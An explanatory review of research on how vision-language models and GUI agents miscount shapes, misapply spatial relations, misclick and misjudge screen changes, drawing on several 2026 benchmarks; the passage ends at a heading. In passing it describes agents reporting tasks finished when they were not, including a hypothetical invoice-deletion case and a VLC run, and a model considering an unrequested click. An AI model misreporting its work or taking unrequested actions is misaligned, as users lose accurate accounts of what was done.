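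Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the miscounts come from a "reference gap" rather than from missing or misreading individual shapes. In a reference gap, the model's words lose their connection to particular shapes. For example, GPT-5.4 mini referred to shapes with phrases like "on the left side" and counted one ellipse twice.

The figures for Claude don't quite establish this, because small recognition errors add up. If the model misjudged each of 19 shapes independently 4.1% of the time, it would get all of them right in only 0.959¹⁹ ≈ 45% of scenes. That estimate is too pessimistic, since many shapes are easy to rule out (a circle is clearly not a triangle). If the model misjudged only members of the class it is counting, which average 3.2 per scene, it would get them all right in 0.959^3.2 ≈ 87% of scenes. The actual 72% lies between the two, so on this rough calculation misread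 shapes could explain anything from about half of the shortfall to all of it.

A second experiment gives better evidence for the reference gap. The researchers printed a number above each shape and changed nothing else. The numbers gave the models a way to refer to each shape without making the shape itself easier to recognise. All five models improved, by 6 to 17.5 points. Faint grid lines instead lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on average, so extra marks alone don't explain the improvement. Losing track of shapes is therefore a cause of miscounts. But Claude gained only about 6 points, which leaves most of its 28-point shortfall unexplained.

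### Correct lists, wrong totals

Sometimes the response already contains the correct answer. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, which also covers clicks, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave models 50 crowded scenes, each with 121 to 200 small shapes of five classes. The models had to list every shape with its class and position, and state the number in each class. The researchers counted a list as exact if every entry matched a different real shape of the same class within 20 pixels and no real shapes were left unmatched.

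GPT-6.1 wrote an exact list for 20 of the 50 scenes but gave the wrong totals in 19 of those. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote an exact list for 39 scenes and got the totals wrong in all 39. It called some tilted squares "diamonds", which the researchers accepted. In one scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly but gave totals that add up to 188.

The results suggest that GPT-6.1 may hardly use its own list when it states totals, rather than tallying it badly. Its totals were off by 10.8 per scene, summed over the five classes, when it had to give them before the list, and by 10.1 when it gave them afterwards. Had it been tallying the list, the error should have fallen more. Sonnet 5.5's error did fall, from 35.0 to 18.5. Counting the entries with a few lines of code brought GPT-6.1's error down to 1.6, and Sonnet's to 0.4 once the code treated diamonds as squares.

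The effect seems to occur only with long lists that include several classes. On photographs with only one kind of object, these two models' stated totals were about as accurate as their lists. On document pages and aerial images, the totals were also fairly close to the lists, but the lists contained only 68% to 88% of the objects, so counting the listed objects with code helped little.

By contrast, Gemini 3.8 Flash's stated totals were closer to the truth than its lists at its lowest reasoning setting. Of its 50 lists, 45 (90%) were defective, for instance because entries lacked a class or repeated the same coordinates. With default reasoning, 12% were defective. Shi and colleagues compared the lists and totals of GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 at the lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might also improve those models' totals.

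### Is the image encoder at fault?

When GPT-6.1 writes a correct list but a wrong total, the image encoder can't have caused the error, because the model has already extracted everything it needs from the picture. In other cases it is harder to tell whether the encoder failed to pass on the information or the language part failed to use it.

Several studies suggest that the errors arise in the language part of the model. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model on artificial images with at most 49 objects. A probe could read the correct number from the encoder's output for up to 120 objects, but the model itself gave wrong numbers. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) also reports that the true count is present early in the model's processing. This resembles the squiggle test, in which a probe did better than the model's own answers.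 *The Count Is There* warns about a different kind of probe, which predicts from the encoder's output whether the model will make a mistake. Clutter changes the encoder's output and also causes more mistakes, so such a probe may only be detecting clutter.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted model errors by testing behaviour instead of internal states. They asked four open models factual questions about pictured landmarks, celebrities, animals and plants. One model said a pictured moth lived on the east coast of North America. When the researchers asked whether it was a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, the model said yes. For 13% to 21% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset, the model recognised the subject but could only answer once the question named it. For 6% to 26%, the model failed to recognise the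 subject. In the largest group of errors, the model couldn't give the fact even with the name. These questions involve no arrangement, and the researchers caution that their categories don't identify the cause of an error. Still, the results show that a model can recognise something and fail to use what it knows about it.

The gap between what the image encoder captures and what the model answers is probably widest in small models. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared how people and 45 models group things, for example by picking the odd one out of three colours or objects. Seven open vision-language models with at most 8 billion parameters did worst. None clearly beat guessing on objects and only three did on colours, although image encoders tested on their own did better. Among 23 closed models, ten beat the best encoder on objects and eight on colours.

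Other results do point to a problem with how models read the image. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking found the marked Sokoban cell 83.3% of the time when the board was given as text, but only 23.3% when it was given as a picture. Zhang and colleagues then trained only its vision module to read boards. Its score on pictures rose to 90.8%, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. This is good evidence of a fault on the visual side, although the training may have made existing information easier for the language part to use rather than adding missing information.

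The same model can fail for different reasons on different tasks. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribe small grid drawings and then answer questions such as how many different paths lead from one corner to another. In 115 of its 144 wrong answers, the model had transcribed the drawing perfectly and then miscounted. When Liu supplied larger grids as exact text and let the model write code, it answered 57 of 60 questions correctly. With code to do the counting, the remaining difficulty was reading large grids from the picture. In a single look, the model missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. A better encoder would therefore do little for the small drawings but could help with the large ones.

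### Screens that resemble these tests

Levental's grids and the counting scenes are artificial, so any link to real software is an inference from how the screens look. A seat map is probably the closest match to the grid of squares. It shows dozens of near-identical coloured boxes, often with row numbers and seat letters only at the edges, and an agent has to pick one by position. The Sokoban results suggest that those edge labels would help a lot. In a week-view calendar, free time is blank space, and the agent has to work out its day and hour from the labels in the margins. A month view should be easier because each cell contains a date, much like the squares with digits inside them.

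Reading a table of user permissions with a checkbox in every cell combines position and counting. To count the people with editing rights, an agent has to stay in one column, tell ticked boxes from empty ones and keep its place. Finding the right icon in a toolbar of small grey ones is more like the search for a green L, because the icons share a colour, a size and many strokes, and only the combination identifies the right one.

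Because of the mismatch between lists and totals, an agent that ticks boxes in a long form might tell its user the wrong number of ticked boxes, even if every click was correct. A program that counts the recorded clicks would avoid that mistake.

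## Do the same failures appear on real interfaces?

Some of the same failures appear on real interfaces, at least in small models. Three open models clicked named elements on web pages correctly about 90% of the time, but only 35% to 66% of the time when the instruction identified the same elements by referring to a neighbouring one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored badly on a second test of relational instructions, but problems with that test make their scores hard to interpret. The little evidence on newer models is more encouraging.

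### Named targets and described targets

Wang and colleagues built their test, GUI-Perturbed, from saved copies of real web pages. The copies keep each page's code, so a browser can display the page again with controlled changes. The researchers chose 390 steps, each with one correct element, from recorded web tasks and generated a direct and a relational instruction for each. The relational instruction refers to the clickable element nearest to the target and gives a direction (above, below, left or right).

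The three models are Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model; UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after heavy training on interface data; and GTA1-7B, which is UI-TARS-1.5-7B after reinforcement learning that rewarded clicks inside the target. The table gives the share of clicks that hit the target, averaged over runs with and without chain-of-thought.

| Model | Direct | Relational | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
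|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |

At normal zoom, accuracy with relational instructions was lower by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5. Failure to see the elements can't explain this, because the models found the same elements in the same screenshots when the instruction named them. Having to find two elements, the neighbour and the target, would explain only a small part of UI-TARS-1.5's drop. If it found each of them 91% of the time, it would find both about 83% of the time (0.91²), but its accuracy was 35%.

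With relational instructions, UI-TARS-1.5 scores 10 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL, which a developer would not expect from standard scores alone. UI-TARS-1.5 scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL on ScreenSpot-v2 and clearly higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, a related but harder benchmark.

Some of the errors are odd. When asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", one model correctly wrote that this was "Interactions" but then clicked a link on the right. When asked for the button above "May 17th 2023", a model reasoned that a heart-shaped button would save the activity to the user's favourites, which it had not been asked to do.

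### Zoom, restyling and written reasoning

Wang and colleagues displayed every page in four ways: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and with restyled and reordered buttons. Only the 70% zoom consistently lowered accuracy, by 3 to 8 points. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons, compared with one for restyling and none for smaller text.

The researchers' explanation is that the models have memorised where elements tend to be at one scale, and some clicks did land where the target had been before the zoom. But zooming to 70% also cuts each target to about half its area (0.7² = 0.49), and smaller targets are harder to hit. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

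Restyling barely changed average accuracy because its effects mostly cancelled out. It changed the outcome of 698 of 4,680 clicks, turning 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits. Zooming changed 726 outcomes, but twice as many hits became misses as misses became hits. So after a redesign, an agent can start to miss buttons it used to hit, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

Chain-of-thought reasoning helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5 with relational instructions but could mislead them on direct ones, which they handle well without it. UI-TARS-1.5 lost 63 points on relational instructions without reasoning and 49 with it. GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition, possibly because the format was unfamiliar. GTA1 was trained to output only coordinates, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt a reasoning prompt from UI-TARS-1.5.

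### Training that didn't help

The researchers then tried to fix UI-TARS-1.5 by training it on altered web pages like those in the test. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 8, B has only eight columns and A has only eight rows, so training adjusted a number of parameters equal to 0.042% of the model's total.

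Training on 6,500 examples lowered average accuracy on unaltered pages from 63.3% to 63.1%, regardless of which kinds of alteration the examples contained. One pass through about 25,000 examples lowered it to 62.9%. Three passes lowered it to 61.4%, and accuracy on direct instructions at 70% zoom fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. Training on 25,000 examples from existing datasets also gave an average of 62.9% on unaltered pages.

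Most of these changes are too small to mean much on their own, but none is an improvement, and the longest training run clearly made performance worse. Rank-8 LoRA is designed to use little compute, so the result doesn't rule out that fuller training would work. GTA1's lead over the other two models hints that reinforcement learning might help, although GTA1 also had different training data.

All three models have about 7 billion parameters and are derived from the same earlier model. Wang and colleagues tested no frontier models. The main source of evidence on frontier models is a second benchmark.

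### Pairs that differ in one relation

*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested 19 models on 994 items covering seven relations. Each item is paired with another that has the same screenshot and landmark but a different relation. For example, the target is the icon to the right of "break debugger" in one item and the icon to the left of it in the other. A model that always clicks the most prominent icon can therefore get at most one of the two right.

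Of the 994 items, 290 use real desktop screenshots from an earlier benchmark, UI-Vision, and 704 use computer-generated screens. Containment (inside or outside a panel) and occlusion (fully visible or partly hidden) appear only on the generated screens.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 31.3% on the full set and 32.4% on 185 items that people had checked. On the full set, GPT-5 scored 26.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which anyone can run on a single graphics card, scored 22.0%. Position in a list was the only relation that several models handled well, and the best five scored 80% to 83% on it. The highest score on left and right was 51%, from Opus 4.7, and the highest on above and below was 32%, from GPT-5.

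A model that misses such an item may have confused left with right and clicked the twin's target, or it may have clicked somewhere else. To separate these cases, Jahin and Parvez sorted all 18,886 clicks by where they landed. In the table, the "other candidate" is the element that would have been correct for the twin. The small remainder in each row consists of answers without a readable coordinate.

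| Relation | On target | On other candidate | Outside both | Target's share of clicks on a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |
| Above / below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| Left / right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Nearest / farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
| Same row / same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Visible / partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
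| Inside / outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |

Between 60% and 92% of clicks landed outside both candidates. When a click did land on a candidate, it was usually the right one, except for the last two relations, where the choice was statistically no better than chance. On the checked items, Opus 4.7 chose correctly in 60 of the 62 clicks that landed on a candidate, and GPT-5 in 54 of 57. Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures come from not locating the candidates, and that the models largely understand the relations.

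The figure for rows and columns is the least certain. When the researchers also counted clicks that landed near a candidate, the target's share fell from 73% to 53%. This matters because an agent needs the "same row" relation in the invoice list.

The containment result is doubtful too. The paper sometimes describes these pairs as an inner element and the panel around it. But the researchers also required that the two targets not overlap, and no click fell inside both boxes. An element inside a panel overlaps it, so it isn't clear what these items test.

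### Understanding the relation or locating the element?

GUI-Perturbed suggests that the models can locate elements but fail on relations, while the table above suggests the reverse. The two benchmarks mostly cover different models, so both could be right. But the evidence from GUI-PRIMITIVES that models have trouble locating elements is weaker than it looks.

It treats every click outside both candidates as a failure to locate them, but many of those clicks land on the landmark, the element that the instruction names. When asked for the element above "replace", for example, Opus 4.7 clicked "replace" itself. On the relations where the researchers counted such errors, they make up 28% of Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. In these cases the model found the landmark but didn't move on to its neighbour, which looks more like a failure to apply the relation.

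Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 also each clicked almost the same spot for both twins in about a quarter of the pairs they failed, even though the relation had changed. The 60 correct choices out of 62 are consistent with this, because that count excludes every item on which the model clicked the landmark or an unrelated element.

Jahin and Parvez did not include a control like the one in GUI-Perturbed. They never asked the models to click the same targets by name, so their results don't show how many of those targets the models could have hit under any instruction.

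Their paper also contradicts itself about the cause. One section argues that the relation word is what confuses the models. It observes that models get both twins right less often than the square of their accuracy, which is what one would expect if the two answers were independent. But that comparison assumes that both twins are equally easy, and they aren't. From the paper's figures, the 19 models together hit about 23.3% of the "left of" targets and 6.4% of the "right of" targets, an average of 14.8%. With independent answers, a model with those rates would get both twins right

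0.233 × 0.064 ≈ 1.5%

of the time, while the square of the average is 0.148² ≈ 2.2%. The product of two unequal rates is always smaller than the square of their average. A model that simply finds things on the left more easily would therefore fall below the line without misunderstanding a single word.

Some errors do reflect confusion about "right of", though. Of the clicks that landed on a candidate, 28% went to the wrong side when the instruction said "right of", compared with 3% for "left of". The researchers suspect a habit learned from software that puts its main controls on the left. If so, not all models have it, since those in GUI-Perturbed did better with "right" than with "left".

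### What marking the candidates shows

In a further experiment, Jahin and Parvez printed a number on each of the two candidates and asked four models for the number of the correct one.

| Model | Clicking, no marks | Choosing between two marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

The first three gains, which the paper presents as large, are less impressive than they look because the marks turn the task into a choice between two options, so guessing now scores 50%. OS-Atlas, an open model specialised in interfaces, could have reached its 52% by guessing. Qwen2.5-VL did only slightly better, and on list positions, the one relation it had handled well, its score fell from 81% to about 49%.

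GPT-5's 87% is the informative result because it means the model must usually understand the relation well enough to pick the right element from two. This supports the view that GPT-5's main problem lies elsewhere, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 merely fails to see the candidates. When two elements are marked, a model can check each against the instruction, but without the marks it has to start from the landmark and work out which of perhaps a hundred elements fits the relation.

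Claude Opus 4.7's score of 40% with marks is hard to explain, because it is worse than guessing and the model almost never chose the wrong candidate without marks. Jahin and Parvez suggest that Opus already does internally what the marks are meant to help it do, but then it should have scored high. Perhaps something went wrong with the marks or with how the researchers' program read the answers. The paper offers no evidence either way, so this small gain is a poor basis for any conclusion about Opus.

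Asking for step-by-step reasoning about the relation raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only half a point. The model named the relation correctly and still gave the wrong coordinates, like the model that wrote "Interactions" and clicked on the other side. Across both benchmarks, these models probably interpret "above" or "left of" correctly most of the time but often fail to turn it into a position on the screen. That would explain GPT-5's success with marks, the clicks on landmarks and the large drops in GUI-Perturbed. This is an inference, because neither study traced what happens inside a model between reading the relation and producing the click.

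The researchers also found that ten models ranked similarly on this test and on ScreenSpot-Pro, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). With only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.11 to 0.98. The rankings would also be similar if both tests mainly measured the ability to hit small targets. No single relation's score usefully predicted success on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the correlation is not evidence that weakness with relations causes wrong clicks in general.

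### How far to trust the low scores

Jahin and Parvez's appendix implies that GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 together hit the target in about 11% of attempts on real screenshots, although the paper describes accuracy there as essentially zero for every model. In 580 attempts, the two models clicked on a candidate 70 times, and 91% of those clicks, or about 64, were on the target. The other 17 models hit the target in about 1% of attempts.

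For many of those 17, the cause is the screenshots more than the relations. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the original UI-Vision benchmark, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 1.2% of targets with basic instructions and 0.5% with spatial ones. Both scores are too low to show whether relations make the task harder. Half of the real targets in *GUI-PRIMITIVES* cover less than 0.05% of the screen, which is tiny even compared with targets in ScreenSpot-Pro.

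However, target size alone can't explain Opus 4.7's results. By Fu and colleagues' figures, it hits 57.4% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, which are not much larger.

Models that can find elements in UI-Vision give a better comparison. *GroundGUI* (2026) lists UI-TARS-7B, the predecessor of the model in GUI-Perturbed, at 20.1% with basic instructions, 24.3% with instructions that describe an element's function and 8.4% with spatial ones. The drop with spatial instructions agrees with those on web pages and extends the finding to desktop software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older general model, drops less in Fu and colleagues' list, from 9.5% to 7.6%. Specialised models can now find most elements in these screenshots, and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives overall scores of 66.9% and 70.0% for the two best.

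Coordinate conversion may have lowered some of the closed models' scores. Providers shrink large images, so Jahin and Parvez resized the screenshots first and scaled the answers back up. They had noticed the problem when GPT-5 returned the point (662, 541) for a target on a 4K screenshot that spans 1774 to 2113 horizontally and 1586 to 1618 vertically. They attribute the error to the screenshot being shrunk to about 1024 pixels wide. But scaling up from that width gives (2482, 2029), well outside the target, while scaling up from about 1300 pixels would put the point inside it. They corrected for shrinking before the final runs and checked the correction, so the discrepancy may not have affected the results.

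Errors in converting coordinates can greatly change a model's score. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *PointerBench*, a test of precise clicks, that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% because it answered on its usual 1000 by 1000 grid when they had asked for pixels. Converting its answers to pixels raised the score to 78.1%. The program in *GUI-PRIMITIVES* is supposed to handle different coordinate systems, but very low scores, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 7.3%, could still reflect conversion errors.

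The generated screens are weak in a different way because they share a fixed layout, so a click that is correct on one is often correct on another. When the researchers swapped in a screenshot from another item about the same relation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 14.8%, compared with 22.0% with the right screenshot, so part of the score probably doesn't depend on the relation.

Jahin and Parvez also interpret most misses on these screens as slight imprecision, because 60% to 76% of clicks landed within two box diagonals of the target's centre. That margin is far too wide, since for a square target of the median size it covers an area equal to about a third of the screen. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered nearly half of all items with the top left corner and still counted as "close" 62% of the time.

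The paper reports that people scored 96.9%, 65 points above Opus 4.7. But the people only had to choose between two boxes, not find the target on an unmarked screen, and their score is for the majority vote of five annotators. They would surely have beaten Opus 4.7's 32% on an unmarked screen, but we don't know by how much.

### Ambiguous instructions

Relational instructions can also cause reasonable answers to be marked wrong. If a toolbar has ten buttons in one row, including Paste, a click on any of the other nine could be a reasonable answer to "the control in the same row as Paste". *GUI-PRIMITIVES* would count eight of those nine as misses outside both candidates. The annotators accepted 185 of 196 sampled instructions as unambiguous, but they were also choosing between two given boxes, so they may not have thought of other possible answers.

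GUI-Perturbed has a milder form of this problem. Its program picks the clickable element nearest the target as the landmark, but another element may be closer to that landmark than the target is. If two buttons sit above "Email", one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, "the button above 'Email'" fits both. The researchers reviewed every step by hand and rejected ambiguous instructions, but they report no human score, so we can't tell how many unclear ones remain.

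In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write many descriptions of the same element on Windows screenshots. Descriptions based only on relative position often fitted more than one element, so the researchers added visual details to those descriptions. They then reviewed the results by hand, which left 1,712 instructions for 100 elements.

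Even with these clearer instructions, 12 models missed fairly often. OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, missed 13.5% of the time, UI-TARS-1.5-7B 20.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 41.2%. When the researchers added spelling mistakes, synonyms or paraphrases to only the plainest descriptions, these three models missed at most 5% of the time. So the wording matters little, and the misses come from what the description refers to. The models missed more often when a description relied more on position and less on appearance.

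UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 65% of the relational targets in GUI-Perturbed but only 21% here. Many of the instructions here also include visual clues, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that purely positional wording, and perhaps some leftover ambiguity, accounts for part of the drop on web pages.

Jandial and colleagues also cropped the screenshots to the area around each target. This should have helped if the models were failing because they couldn't make out the element. It mostly didn't, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's miss rate rose to 33.2%. The researchers chose targets partly for being easy to see, so we can't conclude much about tiny icons from this result. But it is further evidence that models can miss a clearly visible element because of how the instruction describes it.

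### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable relational test of GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. The closest evidence is a set of 500 spreadsheet tasks in *PointerBench*, which tested the previous generation of models. Some of these tasks identify the target cell by its offset from another cell. Across all 500 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 97.8% and Claude Fable 5 97.6%.

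Sacco and colleagues report that UI-Venus-2-9B, a recent small model specialised in clicking, hit 3.0% of the relative offsets but at least 89% of ordinary cells and headers. This is the same pattern as in GUI-Perturbed, but more extreme and in a newer model.

Opus 5 must have scored far higher than 3.0% on the relative offsets. A score of 3.0% is only possible with at least 33 items, and Opus 5 missed just six of the 500 tasks. Even if all six were relative offsets, it got at least 82% of them right (27 of 33), and probably more.

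Spreadsheets are a favourable case, however, because every row has a number and every column has a letter. A model can work out that the cell two to the right of B14 is D14, then look for D14 by name. Most interfaces have no such labels. An agent looking for the Delete icon beside invoice 4518 has to follow the row across the screen, and no published result shows how reliably the newest models do this.

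## Can an agent tell what changed on the screen?

Agents built on open models often misjudge what their last action changed. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) traced 61 of one agent's 223 failed desktop tasks to mistakes in comparing the screen before and after an action. Stronger models usually spot changes between photographs, but no comparable test of them on screenshots seems to have been published.

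After every action, an agent has to compare the new screen with the previous one to tell whether its click worked, a dialog opened, a list changed order, or the record it was working on moved.

Suppose the clerk with the invoice list also wants the agent to delete invoice 4471, because Brandt Logistics has cancelled it. The agent first deletes the duplicate at the bottom. The program then reloads the list with the newest entries at the top. Osei Catering's invoice for 912.00 is now in the first row, where Brandt's was. If the agent clicks at the position it had planned, it deletes Osei's invoice instead of Brandt's.

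An agent can miss the change. The list in its new screenshot looks much the same as before, with a bin icon at the end of every row, so the agent clicks where Brandt's row used to be.

The agent can also notice the change but mistake its cause. It sees that Brandt is no longer at the top, concludes that it already deleted that invoice, and reports that the job is done even though 4471 is still in the list.

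The screenshot may also be out of date. If a list of invoices reorders between the screenshot and the click, the agent can read the screenshot correctly and still delete the wrong invoice.

### Spotting a difference between two pictures

Wan and colleagues published VDiff-Bench in September 2026 to test the ability to notice changes. It has 1,756 questions about 1,543 pairs of similar images. Each question offers four statements: one real difference, two plausible but false ones, and "There is no difference between the two images." Every pair contains a change, so the "no difference" statement is always wrong.

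The questions cover ten kinds of change. Five are semantic changes to the content of the scene, in which something moves, acts differently, changes colour, appears or disappears, or is replaced. Four are low-level changes to the image's overall colour, noise, texture or lighting. The tenth is text, which includes edits as small as one replaced digit or two swapped letters.

The table gives the scores of eight of the eleven models. The last column is calculated from the paper's rates for each kind of low-level change.

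| Model | Semantic | Text | Low-level | Chose "no difference", all questions | Chose "no difference", low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 92.8% | 90.0% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.8% | 92.3% | 88.8% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.1% | 89.1% | 89.7% | 0.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 5.2% | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.0% | 90.0% | 40.7% | 21.8% | 48% |
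| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 24.8% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.7% | 66.5% | 16.0% | 36.8% | 76% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.5% | 52.5% | 8.7% | 43.1% | 81% |

The three small open models missed most low-level changes altogether. On semantic and text changes, they answered "no difference" only about 8% to 20% of the time, compared with about 3% for GPT-5.4 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since Grok 4.3, a large commercial model, got only 5.3% of the noise questions right.

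Noise and texture rarely matter on a computer screen, but some low-level changes do. Many programs dim the whole window behind a dialog, which resembles a change in lighting. GPT-5.4 got 76.4% of the lighting questions right and Grok 4.3 got 55.9%. A button that turns from grey to blue is more like a colour change in one region, which GPT-5.4 identified 92.4% of the time.

The most worrying category for an agent is things that appear or disappear, as a dialog or a table row might. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 79.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored 61.7%. Even these scores may be too high, because Wan and colleagues found that capitalisation and punctuation alone, without the images, were enough to pick the right answer 61.2% of the time in this category. However, many of the image pairs are puzzle drawings or surveillance footage, where the missing object can be much harder to spot than a dialog.

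VDiff-Bench also can't measure false alarms, because it contains no pairs of identical images. This is a serious gap, because when a click does nothing, the right answer is "no difference". A model that always reported a change could do well on the benchmark and still cause an agent to treat every click as successful.

The models had to answer with a single letter, so an agent that writes out its reasoning might do better. The benchmark includes no screenshots from working agents, and its results don't cover any Anthropic models. It also predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

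### Before and after a click

Ma and colleagues studied the comparison on working desktops, using an agent with one component that plans, one that acts and one that checks each action by comparing the screenshots before and after it. With GUI-Owl-32B, an open model specialised in interfaces, the checks were right about 80% of the time. The researchers attributed 61 of the agent's 223 failed tasks on OSWorld-Verified to the checks. In 43 of these, the model misidentified what had changed, and in the other 18 it identified the change correctly but misjudged whether the action had succeeded.

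Wrong checks were mainly a problem in spreadsheet and slide programs, where they accounted for 35 of the 68 failures. They accounted for none of the 24 failures in image editing, email and operating system tasks.

Some changes are very small. For example, a click beside a letter in a document may only move the text cursor. Other changes are scattered across the screen, such as when a user picks another year in a calendar and most of the window redraws. An action can also put the right value in the right spreadsheet cell but damage another part of the sheet, and checking only the target cell will miss that damage.

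The researchers then built a checker that works in steps:

1. Ordinary image-processing code compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the regions that differ. It also marks where the agent clicked.
2. The model describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as a clock that has moved on by a minute. At this stage it knows where the click landed but not what the click was meant to achieve.
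3. The model receives the intended action and decides whether it succeeded.

The new checker was right 87.5% of the time. The agent now failed 199 tasks. Wrong checks caused 27 of those failures, and misidentified changes accounted for only 14. Average success over three runs rose from 37.8% to 44.9%. Success also rose with the three other models tested. With Kimi K2.5, it went from 52.4% to 59.7%, so the benefit isn't limited to weak models.

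Most of the improvement seems to come from describing the changes before judging them. The boxes alone raised GUI-Owl-32B's success rate by 0.3 points, while describing and judging in separate steps without boxes raised it by 4.3. Using both raised it by 7.0. Telling the model the purpose of the click during the description stage lowered success by 1.4 points. The effect is small, but it suggests that a model told what should have happened is more likely to report that it did.

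Better checks don't always lead to more finished tasks, because the agent still has to work out what to do next. In the spreadsheet program, failures due to wrong checks fell from 23 to 11, but total failures rose from 37 to 41.

Pixel comparison also has limits. If a list of invoices scrolls by one row, nearly every pixel in it changes, although the invoices are the same. *ViBR* (2026), which describes a system that replays software bugs from screen recordings, reports that even small differences in scaling can mislead traditional image comparison. The system instead uses a vision-language model to judge whether a recorded screen and a live one are in the same functional state. The F1 score for these judgments was 0.62 when the model had only the recorded frame from before the action, 0.72 when it also had the frame from after the action, and 0.87 when the relevant region was marked as well.

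If an agent can read a list of interface elements, simple rules may be enough to detect some changes. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) detects new dialogs by checking that two successive observations show the same screen, then scoring any new elements. The model does not have to compare the two visually.

### More screenshots can make clicks worse

Showing an agent more screenshots might help it keep track of the screen. In June 2026, *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues) tested one version of this with GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. The agent already received its own last three screenshots, and the study added screenshots from earlier recorded runs of related tasks, which it calls visual memory.

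They also built an improved version that stores only the part of the screen that an action changed. It selects examples to fit the current part of the task and, before each action, checks whether the agent has gone wrong.

An AI judge labelled the failures, and one task could have several labels. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages of all 316 tasks.

| Type of failure | No visual memory | Full screenshots | Improved version |
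|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or conclusion | 261 (82.6%) | 237 (75.0%) | 212 (67.1%) |
| Misread screen | 231 (73.1%) | 220 (69.6%) | 102 (32.3%) |
| Failure to find a hidden command | 212 (67.1%) | 249 (78.8%) | 166 (52.5%) |
| Right target, inaccurate click | 87 (27.5%) | 114 (36.1%) | 71 (22.5%) |

With full screenshots, the agent planned and read the screen a little better, but it missed the intended target in 27 more tasks and failed more often to find commands inside menus or behind shortcuts. Overall success rose only slightly, from 18.3% to 20.4%.

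In one task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without visual memory, it opened the wrong menu. With full screenshots, it chose the right icon but clicked in the wrong place. With the improved version, it clicked the icon correctly. Choi and colleagues argue that full screenshots fill the model's input with irrelevant detail. An old screenshot may also lead the agent to copy a step that doesn't fit the current screen.

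The improved version raised success from 20.4% to 27.2% and more than halved the number of tasks with a misread screen. Most of the gain in success came from cropping the screenshots, which alone raised the rate to 25.8%. But cropping hardly reduced misread screens, which still affected 68.3% of tasks. The paper credits the better selection of examples for the large drop in misread screens, but the full version also includes the error check, and the reported results don't separate the two.

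These categories cover more than change detection. "Misread screen" includes both believing that a dialog is open when it isn't and selecting the wrong object. "Wrong plan or conclusion" includes assuming that a failed action succeeded. In a task with the video player VLC, for instance, the agent misclicked the Play button and concluded that it had finished.

The study shows that extra images can make clicking less accurate, at least for a small model. It doesn't show whether an agent would benefit from seeing more of its own earlier screenshots, because the added pictures came from other runs.

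### Keeping a written record of changes

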